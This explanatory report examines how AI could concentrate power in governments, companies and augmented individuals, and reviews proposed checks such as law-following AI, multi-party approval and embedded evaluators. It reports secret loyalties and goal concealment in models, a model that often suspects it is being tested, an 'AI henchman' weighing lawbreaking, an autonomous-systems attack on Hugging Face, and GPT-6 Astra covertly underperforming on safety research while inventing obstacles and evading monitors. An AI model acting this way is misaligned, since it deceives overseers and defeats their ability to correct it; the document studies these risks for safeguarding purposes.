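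Another risk is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the government but works for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors think an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary. Checks on the president would not help much, since he might be deceived too. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals, but the report describes this deception as basic and easy to discover. It also says that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult in 2025. This will become easier if methods of concealment improve faster than methods of detection, but nobody knows whether they will.

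The third risk is that only a few people have access to the most capable AI systems. This could be dangerous even if the government and the army used little AI. Few organisations can afford to develop leading models, and a government might merge their projects for security reasons. Companies also have good reasons, such as preventing terrorism, to keep dangerous capabilities from the public and most of their own staff, which could leave those capabilities with a handful of executives and officials.

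Of these risks, AI loyalty to one leader seems to need the fewest unusual assumptions. It requires no secret plot or great lead over competitors, since most employers want software that does what they tell it. But the AI must be able to replace soldiers and officials, not just help them.

### States that need their citizens less

A government could also become less responsive without anyone planning to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

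If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits would supply most of the state's revenue. If taxes on workers supply 80 per cent of a state's income and a tenth of the workers strike or emigrate, the state loses 8 per cent of its income. If those taxes supply only 20 per cent, it loses 2 per cent and can more easily ignore the workers.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can buy the support of the army and the elite without taxing everybody else. The comparison is useful, but oil income does not always undermine democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, so established institutions may matter more than the source of a state's income.

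Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people might still vote and be richer and safer than before, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, and protest would have little effect. In the absolute version, people could lose basic freedoms or even the means to live.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But workers and soldiers, whom the state does need, help to keep those elections fair. If the state needed hardly anyone's work, elections would lose that support.

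According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. If AI remained unable to do some important kinds of work, the people who did that work would keep some bargaining power.

### What the US government uses in 2026

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up 105 per cent from 1,757 for 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in pilots or in full use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69 per cent, apparently because it starts from a higher total for 2024.

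Many of these uses are routine office tasks, but 170 of those listed by the Justice Department and 86 of those listed by the Department of Homeland Security support law enforcement. The count also omits some of the most relevant uses. The White House budget office (OMB) exempts the Defense Department in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), and Brookings notes that the inventories do not cover DOGE's use of AI.

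| | Already in use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Chatbots, summaries and some agents that work unattended | Agents that do most civil servants' computer work |
| Law enforcement | Tools that help officials sort tips and support investigations | Automatic action against every violation |
| Control of officials | DOGE's sorting of employees' emails in 2025 | A model of the president's preferences that checks every decision |
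| Armed forces | Video analysis and help with logistics | Robots that replace soldiers and obey one leader |

The best evidence that AI already reduces the need for people comes from the military. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video analysis system, can do what once took 2,000. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 AI agents were running autonomously at the agency by September 2026. Most civilian examples are more modest. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours of a 40-hour week, or 5 per cent.

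That estimate comes from Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, a report on a conference in October. Another speaker, Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department, said his agency no longer had the staff to keep a person involved in every AI task. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, be monitored continuously and report back to humans. An adviser at the border agency still favoured keeping people involved. As Rojas's account shows, human checks can disappear simply because an agency has cut the people who performed them, even if no president is seeking more power.

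### The case for less friction

Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why stronger presidential control would be a bad thing, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. A civil servant who can delay an unlawful order can also delay a lawful policy that voters chose. Ordinary procedure is also slow. Caputo cites the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 comments.

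Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. An AI system that scored asylum applications could reject nearly everyone under one president and accept nearly everyone under the next. Goldsmith replied that this is not dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. He is right in principle, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will obey the law. A president who controls the system may also influence how it interprets the law.

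Delay is a crude safeguard because it holds up lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. A drafter who worries about bad presidents would do better to protect officials who refuse or report illegal orders than to preserve every slow procedure. Rozenshtein wants to keep more, including expert dissent and the professional independence of civil servants. This is reasonable when an order's legality is unclear, since a specialist may notice a problem before a court considers it.

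Some critics of the bureaucracy have the opposite worry, that automation will weaken the president's control over it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* presents automation as a threat to Trump's promise to make the bureaucracy accountable. A president can replace software more easily than he can fire protected officials, but only if somebody in the government understands the software. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI systems for which agencies reported who developed them. A president who replaces civil servants with AI may therefore come to depend on its suppliers.

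### Whether AI could make rulers easier to check

An AI system can keep a fuller record of its work than an official who gives instructions over the phone. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects presidents to have their own AI adviser in the Oval Office, with separate agents for subjects such as defence or legal analysis, which could make it possible to tell which agent gave which advice. Some of the president's questions and the model's answers would probably count as official records, and Congress could refuse to fund the model unless it kept them.

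A record helps only if somebody outside the White House can read it in time. DiNapoli acknowledges that the president might claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office. That delay would have the same weakness as Acton's remedy, in which historians judge a ruler when he can do no more harm. A model might also produce bad advice that matches what the president wants to hear, and even a perfect record would not stop him from acting on it.

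Caputo is more hopeful. He argues that judges, legislators and citizens have had to check whether an agency followed the right procedure because they could not understand its technical reasoning. AI could explain that reasoning and search huge files with little effort, letting them examine the decision itself. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, test results and changes. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited the system properly.

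Agencies do not yet keep such records reliably. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required risk-management information. A system counts as high-impact if it is the main basis for an important decision, and agencies decide which of their own systems qualify. Between 2024 and 2025 they removed 32 systems from the category that receives extra scrutiny, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement.

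Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), so the president cannot simply replace the auditor's findings with his own. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reviewed 11 agencies and found that their reported uses of AI had nearly doubled in a year.

### Why the executive may still gain more

The other branches could thus use AI to check the president, but the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect him to benefit more unless lawmakers intervene. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, they argue that AI favours institutions that can act as a unit. One person can direct the executive branch, which also has far more tasks to automate. Congress has hundreds of members who want different things. AI could help them draft a bill in an hour, but it would not give them a majority, and many would still put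 their party ahead of Congress.

AI could also deprive Congress and the courts of information they now get from people inside the executive. Officials leaked the Pentagon Papers and exposed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to build AI systems that keep secrets and obey orders, and think officials may therefore give these systems the most controversial work. AI tools could help the remaining human whistleblowers reach Congress safely, but there would be fewer of them, and they might know less.

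Court challenges can also take many months, as the one to Trump's tariffs did. An agency that used AI to cancel a million people's benefits in an afternoon could do most of the harm before a judge heard about it. Those people could sue afterwards, but compensation from the federal government is hard to get.

Other checks were already weakening. O'Keefe and colleagues list the mass firing of inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and the growing difficulty of getting preliminary injunctions against government policies. Neither problem began with AI, but both make it harder to discover and stop its misuse.

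They also concede that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works by May 2026, which leaves Congress some time to act. Congress could require agencies' AI systems to send reports directly to its committees or to comply automatically with court orders. A president could veto such a bill, but would find it harder to veto every budget that attached the same conditions to funds for buying the systems.

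## Whether people augmented by AI could act outside existing checks

Congress can attach conditions to the money that federal agencies spend on AI, but it has no similar control over private people who pay for AI themselves. They do not need anyone's vote, their position has no fixed term, and in the United States most constitutional rights do not restrict what they do. But they have no army, veto or power to pardon, and the police can arrest them on an ordinary warrant.

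AI could augment people by giving them a workforce that replaces other people's help, or by making them more intelligent and therefore harder for others to understand and outwit.

### Directing an AI workforce

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). About 10,000 of its AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is about 880,000 hours, or what 440 people work in a year, although an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a mathematician's. Few individuals could match a large company with access to huge data centres, but whoever controls such a company is also a private person.

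Large projects have traditionally needed large human workforces. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. It argues that AI would remove the need both to employ so many people and to convince them that the work is acceptable. The Manhattan Project does not fit this argument well, because most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

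Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, told 80,000 Hours that AI could make money more powerful. A billionaire who wants more staff has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the work, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. AI workers would remove most of these limits, since the billionaire could pay for more copies as long as there were chips to run them. Hadshar would not worry if everybody gained equally, but she expects rich people to gain far more because they can afford more computing power.

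Mathematics suits thousands of AI agents unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas no computer can check whether a plan to win over a legislature will work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore a poor guide to what a private person could do in politics. It may be a better guide to hacking, where an attacker finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked.

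### Raising a person's own intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), asks in *HIA and X-risk part 2* whether it could make AI more likely to wipe out humanity. He considers gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He thinks the most feasible method is genetic and acts before birth, so the people he describes are not augmented by AI. Most of his reasons would still apply to someone who became just as clever through an implant or constant AI assistance.

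Benson-Tilsen suggests that society would be worse at regulating such people because it has little experience of anyone like them. Others might not understand what they were doing, or notice when they were lying or mistaken. The authorities might find it harder to punish them. Parents and teachers might also have more trouble passing their values on to them.

He lists these difficulties without much detail, and some are more convincing than others. An auditor could easily fail to follow a scheme designed by someone far more intelligent. But a prison would hold that person as well as anyone else, so any difficulty in punishing them would have to lie in finding them or proving the case.

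Elsewhere in the post, he argues that a small change in ability could have a large effect, as happens with tax evasion and pirated media. Suppose a swindler needs 12 working days to set up a scheme and an inspector needs 10 to untangle it, so the inspector keeps up. If greater intelligence makes the swindler just 50 per cent more productive, he will need only 8 days per scheme. In a working year of 250 days, he will then set up 31 schemes while the inspector untangles 25, and the backlog will grow every year.

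Benson-Tilsen also worries that people who choose enhancement despite the reasons for caution might be unusually reckless or selfish, and that they might become overconfident if they were the cleverest people around. An early group of them might form a close community, make similar mistakes and fail to notice each other's faults. He compares greater intelligence without greater wisdom to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. These worries extend the claims about corruption and selection from officeholders to enhanced people. The evidence about officeholders is mixed, and there is none yet about enhanced people.

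He wrote the list to test his own support for amplification, and says many of its reasons, as he presents them, are untrue or give the wrong emphasis. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he argues the opposite case, that if everybody becomes more capable, the majority also becomes better at restraining people who break its moral rules. In the invented example, an enhanced inspector who needed only seven days per scheme would have no backlog.

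This reassurance depends on who has access to amplification. In part 2, Benson-Tilsen assumes it would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In part 1, he accepts that a small group with exclusive access might escape regulation, or might start to misbehave because of its advantage. Each use of AI assistance costs money, so access to the best AI assistance may stay unequal for longer than access to a genetic technique.

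Intelligence may also be less useful for gaining power than these arguments assume. One reader replied to Benson-Tilsen that millions of very clever people already exist and almost none of them are doing anything about the dangers of AI. The reader concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence. AI augmentation may also give legislators less time to react than genetic enhancement would. Genetically enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, while an AI assistant can improve with every new model.

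### Which existing checks reach a private person

| Device | Does it reach a private augmented person? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Only indirectly, when voters choose legislators who will regulate them | Law and speed |
| Separated powers | Partly. Legislators and courts can act against them, but no rule divides what they control among rival bodies | Law and speed |
| Term limits | No. Property and ability do not expire on a fixed date | Law |
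| Need for cooperation | Partly. AI can replace employees, but not yet most suppliers | Dependence |
| Rights | Seldom in the United States, more often where constitutional rights apply between private parties | Law |

The gaps in the law existed long before AI, and they mainly concern conduct that is legal. Fraud, bribery and hacking are crimes whether a person commits them alone or with 10,000 AI agents. Private people are easier to prosecute than a president, because they lack the broad immunity for official acts that former US presidents have had since 2024.

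*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats competition and managers' duties to shareholders as private counterparts of the constitutional limits on states. Those duties do little to restrain someone who owns the whole business, because there are no other shareholders to complain. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, add that company leaders have depended on boards and senior executives, whom loyal AI systems could weaken or displace. Executives seem more vulnerable to this than directors, because their influence comes largely from their work, which AI could take over. A board could still dismiss a chief executive who relied on AI, unless she controlled the shareholders' votes.

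In private law, the rule against perpetuities loosely resembles rotation in office, because it limits how long a dead owner can control what happens to their property. Several American states, including South Dakota, have abolished it for trusts. A trust run by AI agents could follow a founder's instructions long after everyone who knew the founder had died.

The European Union has gone furthest in protecting people from private parties that control AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the EU's laws on data protection, digital markets, AI and platform work, and concludes that the remaining task is to connect them. According to the paper, concentrated power is most harmful when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, switch to another provider or have somebody review it. The data protection and AI laws both make exceptions for purely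 personal activities. These exceptions would seldom cover someone who used AI agents to influence a market or an election, but investigators would first have to find out what the agents were doing.

### Checks that developed at human speed

Hadshar's broadest worry is that someone with a vast AI workforce could get around the laws, institutions and social norms that restrain people who seek power. These checks developed over centuries to work at "human speeds and human capability levels".

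The tariff case took ten months to reach a Supreme Court ruling, enough time for more than 80 consecutive 88-hour projects. Elections are slower still, and 80,000 Hours warns that they could have little influence if AI progresses very fast.

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day, and a bank can freeze an account within minutes. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and Hadshar doubts that this will be easy. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or the most computing power, and they may mistake a permanent loss of power for ordinary lobbying. A person with millions of AI workers could also investigate regulators and rivals faster than they could investigate him.

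Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that almost nobody wants a few people to control everything, and that today's rich and powerful would have a lot to lose. Hadshar answered that people often fail to defend their own interests, and might be preoccupied with losing their jobs or with the threat of war. AI might also make its owners so much money that they could buy off anybody able to stop them.

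That explains how resistance could fail, but not why it usually would. Rich people have resisted before when they expected to lose from someone else's power, as some of Malawi's businessmen did when their president tried to abolish his term limit.

Hadshar accepts that institutions could respond in time if the world kept changing at its usual speed, though she does not expect it to. She also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

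Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a private person with 10,000 agents would have to wait years for clinical trials like everyone else. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar point about the slow adoption of AI in safety-critical work.

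The argument from Kapoor and colleagues is convincing for anything that needs a licence, a factory or a hospital. It is weaker for hacking, financial trading and political persuasion, where a person can act first and deal with the authorities later. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as an important source of stability, but think existing ones need serious reform.

### What augmented people would still depend on

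AI workers need electricity, buildings and chips, which hardly anyone can produce alone. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A person who rents agents from one of these companies could lose them overnight if the company or a government cut off the service.

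Stead and Hobbs present these figures as a danger, because whoever controls the supply could gain a huge advantage over everyone else. Concentration makes customers easier to restrain but gives more power to the people who control the suppliers. For example, cutting off one of Amazon's customers would be easy, but cutting off someone who controlled Amazon would be very hard.

Wealth also depends on the state. A share in a company has value only because courts and officials recognise who owns it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the government broke up his oil company. His case shows that money gives little protection against a hostile state, but it is a poor model for controlling private power because a ruler could treat any critic the same way.

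AI might make a secret plan much easier to carry out, but the plan could still be exposed. Suppose a plan needs 40 employees, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and ten outside suppliers, each with a 5 per cent chance. If each person or supplier decides independently, the plan has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI reduces the number of employees to four, that chance rises to 39 per cent, and the ten suppliers together are then more likely than the four employees to expose the plan.

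Many suppliers would notice less than this example assumes. An electricity company knows how much power a customer uses but not what their computers are doing. A company that provides the AI agents can see far more if it monitors how they are used. People who run openly released models on their own machines avoid that scrutiny, though they still have to buy the machines.

Augmented people would also need manual workers. Hadshar agreed with Qureshi that AI may take over office work well before physical work, so builders and electricians might have more bargaining power for a while. 80,000 Hours adds that people may hesitate to use AI to seize power if they fear it will turn on them. Both restraints would weaken as robots and AI systems became more reliable.

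An augmented person's rivals would also have AI. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available ones. Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a journalist or prosecutor could use a model almost as good as a billionaire's.

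However, a similar model does not give them a similar workforce. A newspaper that can afford to run ten copies is badly outnumbered by someone running 10,000. The three-month figure also covers only publicly available models, and 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released.

### What would decide between the two sides

Concentrated power does not lead to catastrophe by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain why the available means of correction would fail. No one has yet explained this for a person who is merely very clever, or who rents AI agents that others can rent too. Rivals could watch such a person, suppliers could cut them off and prosecutors could charge them.

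It is much easier to explain how someone augmented by AI could act outside existing checks if that person has a large lead in AI that nobody else can share. Regulators with weaker models might not understand what the leader was doing, and rivals could not catch up in time to resist. Suppliers might need the leader's business more than the leader needed any one of them. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways such a lead could arise. A company might build it gradually, or gain it suddenly by automating AI research so that each generation of AI improves the next. Somebody could also seize control of a leading system by hacking or coercion. 80,000 Hours notes that automated research might produce only a small or temporary advantage.

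Penalties would also have to rise with what an augmented person could gain. If courts can impose a fine of at most $10 million and half of all offenders are caught, the expected fine is at most $5 million. That can deter someone who would gain $4 million from an offence, but not someone who would gain $50 million. Prison does not become easier to bear as a person gets richer, so it should deter better, but only if the authorities can prove the offence. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a related problem with AI systems instead of augmented people. In its model, the stronger side shows restraint only while it depends heavily enough on the weaker one or would lose enough in a conflict.

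A private person might not need a lead if officials were willing to help. Hadshar thinks a head of state could misuse AI in the armed forces even if several competing companies supplied it. A person augmented by AI could finance that leader's campaign or run systems the government relied on, and receive contracts and protection in return. Elections, courts and term limits would still apply to the leader, and removing the leader might be the quickest way to limit the backer's power.

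## Institutions proposed to check people whose power comes from AI

Voters can remove a politician who protects an AI-augmented backer, but the backer keeps the AI systems. Researchers, companies and legislators have therefore proposed more direct restraints. Most copy a check from older institutions: subordinates refuse unlawful orders, rivals have to agree before anyone can act, inspectors report what they find, or a law imposes duties and penalties. Hardly any have faced a determined abuser yet. For now, the best test is to ask who would enforce each rule and why, as Farrant and Paganelli did with Buchanan.

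### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI systems which replace officials should refuse unlawful orders, as some officials do. Such a system would otherwise carry out the instructions of the person it works for. It would read statutes and cases and reason about them, rather than apply a fixed list of rules programmed by its developers, and would consult a lawyer when the answer was unclear.

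O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but weighs legal penalties against gains. It breaks the law when that helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. Suppose a crime would gain the principal 10 and a conviction would lose the principal 30. If the chance of conviction is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 15, so the henchman declines. If the principal can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by dismissing the prosecutor, the expected loss falls to 3 and the henchman goes ahead. A law-following agent would decline in both cases.

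A henchman could therefore behave well for years while prosecutors are independent. The difference matters most in government, where immunity and pardons weaken the threat of punishment. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that scholars at a meeting in Cambridge disagreed about whether the risk of lawsuits would restrain private users. Those who doubted it argued that insurers would pay many of the claims, and that insurance does not seem to have improved cybersecurity much. Few disputed that lawsuits would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

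Under the proposal, anyone who wanted to use an AI agent in a high-stakes setting such as government would first have to show that the agent follows the law. A self-interested president could defeat this rule if he controlled the agency that judged the evidence. Somebody he could not dismiss would need to give the approval, which is harder to arrange since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A private person with their own model might never apply for permission, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for AI henchmen.

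### Who decides what the law means

An agent can refuse an illegal order only if it can tell that the order is illegal. Even the Supreme Court was divided over whether President Trump's emergency tariffs were legal, so an AI agent in the customs service could not have looked up the answer a year before the ruling.

It could have tried to predict what the courts would do. But judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their published opinions, according to the workshop report, and even briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors. Prediction is also a poor check on a ruler who has chosen the judges. In El Salvador, an agent that correctly predicted the new constitutional chamber's rulings would have helped Bukele run again.

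Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers who else could interpret the rules that AI systems follow. If the systems followed the private intentions of the people who wrote the rules, those people would have too much power. If every government system deferred to one committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts cannot do this today because soldiers would ignore judges who claimed the right to govern. Each system could instead decide for itself what the text reasonably means, but an unforeseen loophole might then let it do something terrible. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules and the systems on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

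Strict obedience to the law would also cause trouble in ordinary life. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and Europe's data protection rules might become much harsher if software applied every rule. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about obedience to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, rather than perfect obedience to every law, and would consider letting an agent take some legal risks.

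These objections apply less to a short list of grave acts. An order to drag legislators out of their chamber before they can vote is much easier to recognise than the exact point at which an agency exceeds its power to regulate imports.

### Open and hidden refusal

An agent might also follow the law only when it believes somebody is watching. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, though it does not show that the model would behave worse.

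*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI ran the test after its staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's underperformance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

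OpenAI accepted that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. After an open refusal, the principal knows what has happened and can explain the order, ask a court whether it is lawful, or give the job to someone else. An investigator can also see later what the principal asked for. Hidden refusal allows none of this and can sabotage lawful work as easily as unlawful work.

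Human officials have always stalled too, as Truman expected them to under Eisenhower. But they stall for many different reasons, and some do the work anyway. Copies of one model may all quietly do the job badly for the same reason. A law-following AI would therefore have to refuse openly as well as correctly, and developers would have to test for both.

### Dividing control of AI systems

If AI soldiers or officials will obey someone, the rules can at least require several people to agree on the order. Forethought suggests two ways to do this for autonomous weapons. In the first, human subordinates each control a small group of weapons, and a senior commander can direct the weapons only through them. In the second, a large group of weapons can act together only after several officials approve, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

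The results below assume that each official decides independently, approves an unlawful order 20 per cent of the time, and wrongly blocks a lawful one 5 per cent of the time.

| Approval needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 5% |
| Two out of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials stops more unlawful orders than relying on one official, and blocks fewer lawful ones. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every unlawful order but also blocks one lawful order in seven, so commanders would press for exceptions in a war. The added protection disappears if a president appoints three people who always think alike, because an unlawful order then goes through 20 per cent of the time under any of these rules. The figure will be higher if the president picks them for loyalty.

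Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a company that built secret loyalties into its systems could not control enough of the armed forces to seize power. The suppliers would have to use different underlying models, because the developer of a shared model could compromise all of them. Procurement officials would operate this safeguard, and a president could weaken it by excluding suppliers on plausible grounds such as cost or security.

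Forethought also wants to prevent executives and heads of state from having capabilities that nobody else can use. It recommends that the public have access to general strategic advice from AI where possible. Tools for finding software flaws would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Weapons research would stay secret, but several government bodies would oversee it. Where the public could not have a capability, auditors, company employees and legislators from all major parties would get the same access as the leaders.

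Sharing access to a dangerous AI system gives more people the chance to misuse it, but Forethought considers access by a single actor worse. It also wants extra rules against misuse where a few people control most of the computing capacity, because others would still have less power than them even with equal access to the model.

The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, and argues that leaders should therefore agree to them early, before any leader knows who will gain the advantage. This is a good argument for acting soon, because a leader who already has a large lead has no such reason to agree.

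*The Digital Gorilla* divides power more broadly, among people, the state, enterprises and the more powerful AI systems. It traces five kinds of power among these four: economic power, formal authority, physical force, influence over what people know, and influence over the stories they believe. Each of the four is meant to restrain the others, much as in a mixed constitution. But an AI system that obeys its owner adds to the owner's strength instead of balancing it. The mixed constitution Polybius described in Rome had a similar weakness, since the consuls usually came from the same families as the senators.

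### A constitution for software agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applies the separation of powers to AI agents that belong to different people and do business with each other online. No single owner can inspect or command them all. In this design, the agents vote on working rules, such as budgets and deadlines, and record them as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. Ordinary software carries out the rules. Human judges settle disputes, and the owner of an agent that misbehaves can lose a deposit. The agents cannot change the basic constitution or how the system rates their performance.

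A panel of judges must have at least five members, none of whom may have links to an agent in the case. No judge may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row, and two-thirds of the panel can take away a member's deposit.

Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough judges would cost 67 to 80 per cent of the project's value, and they call such bribery economically irrational. It is irrational only if the briber stands to gain less than the bribes cost. If five judges had each deposited a fifth of the project's value, the briber would have to compensate four of them, at a cost of 80 per cent, but would still profit if he could then take the project's full value.

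Nobody yet knows how well the design works. When Ruan and Zhang published it in April 2026, the main experiment, with 200 agents over 200 rounds, was still running. They had completed only five-agent pilots, which showed that the experiment was feasible. In the main experiment, a program with fixed decision rules stands in for the human judges, so even a good result will not show how people would behave under pressure or temptation.

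Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that their design has no defence if the judges are compromised and most of the agents are hostile. An owner who doesn't mind losing deposits can keep misbehaving until somebody catches him, so very rich owners are a particular problem. They could also keep their agents out of the system.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Outside researchers used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Its example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened at a much earlier stage of development than pre-release testing.

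In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun this work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

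| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
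| Duration | Open-ended commitment | Four months |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises the company's power to redact. Both points matter because a company that cannot suppress a conclusion may still remove the evidence that would persuade people of it.

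Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a case of this kind. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned how the two versions differed only because METR had access, but could not see most of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

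At OpenAI, information from staff is harder to use. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because readers can at least see that something is missing.

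In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

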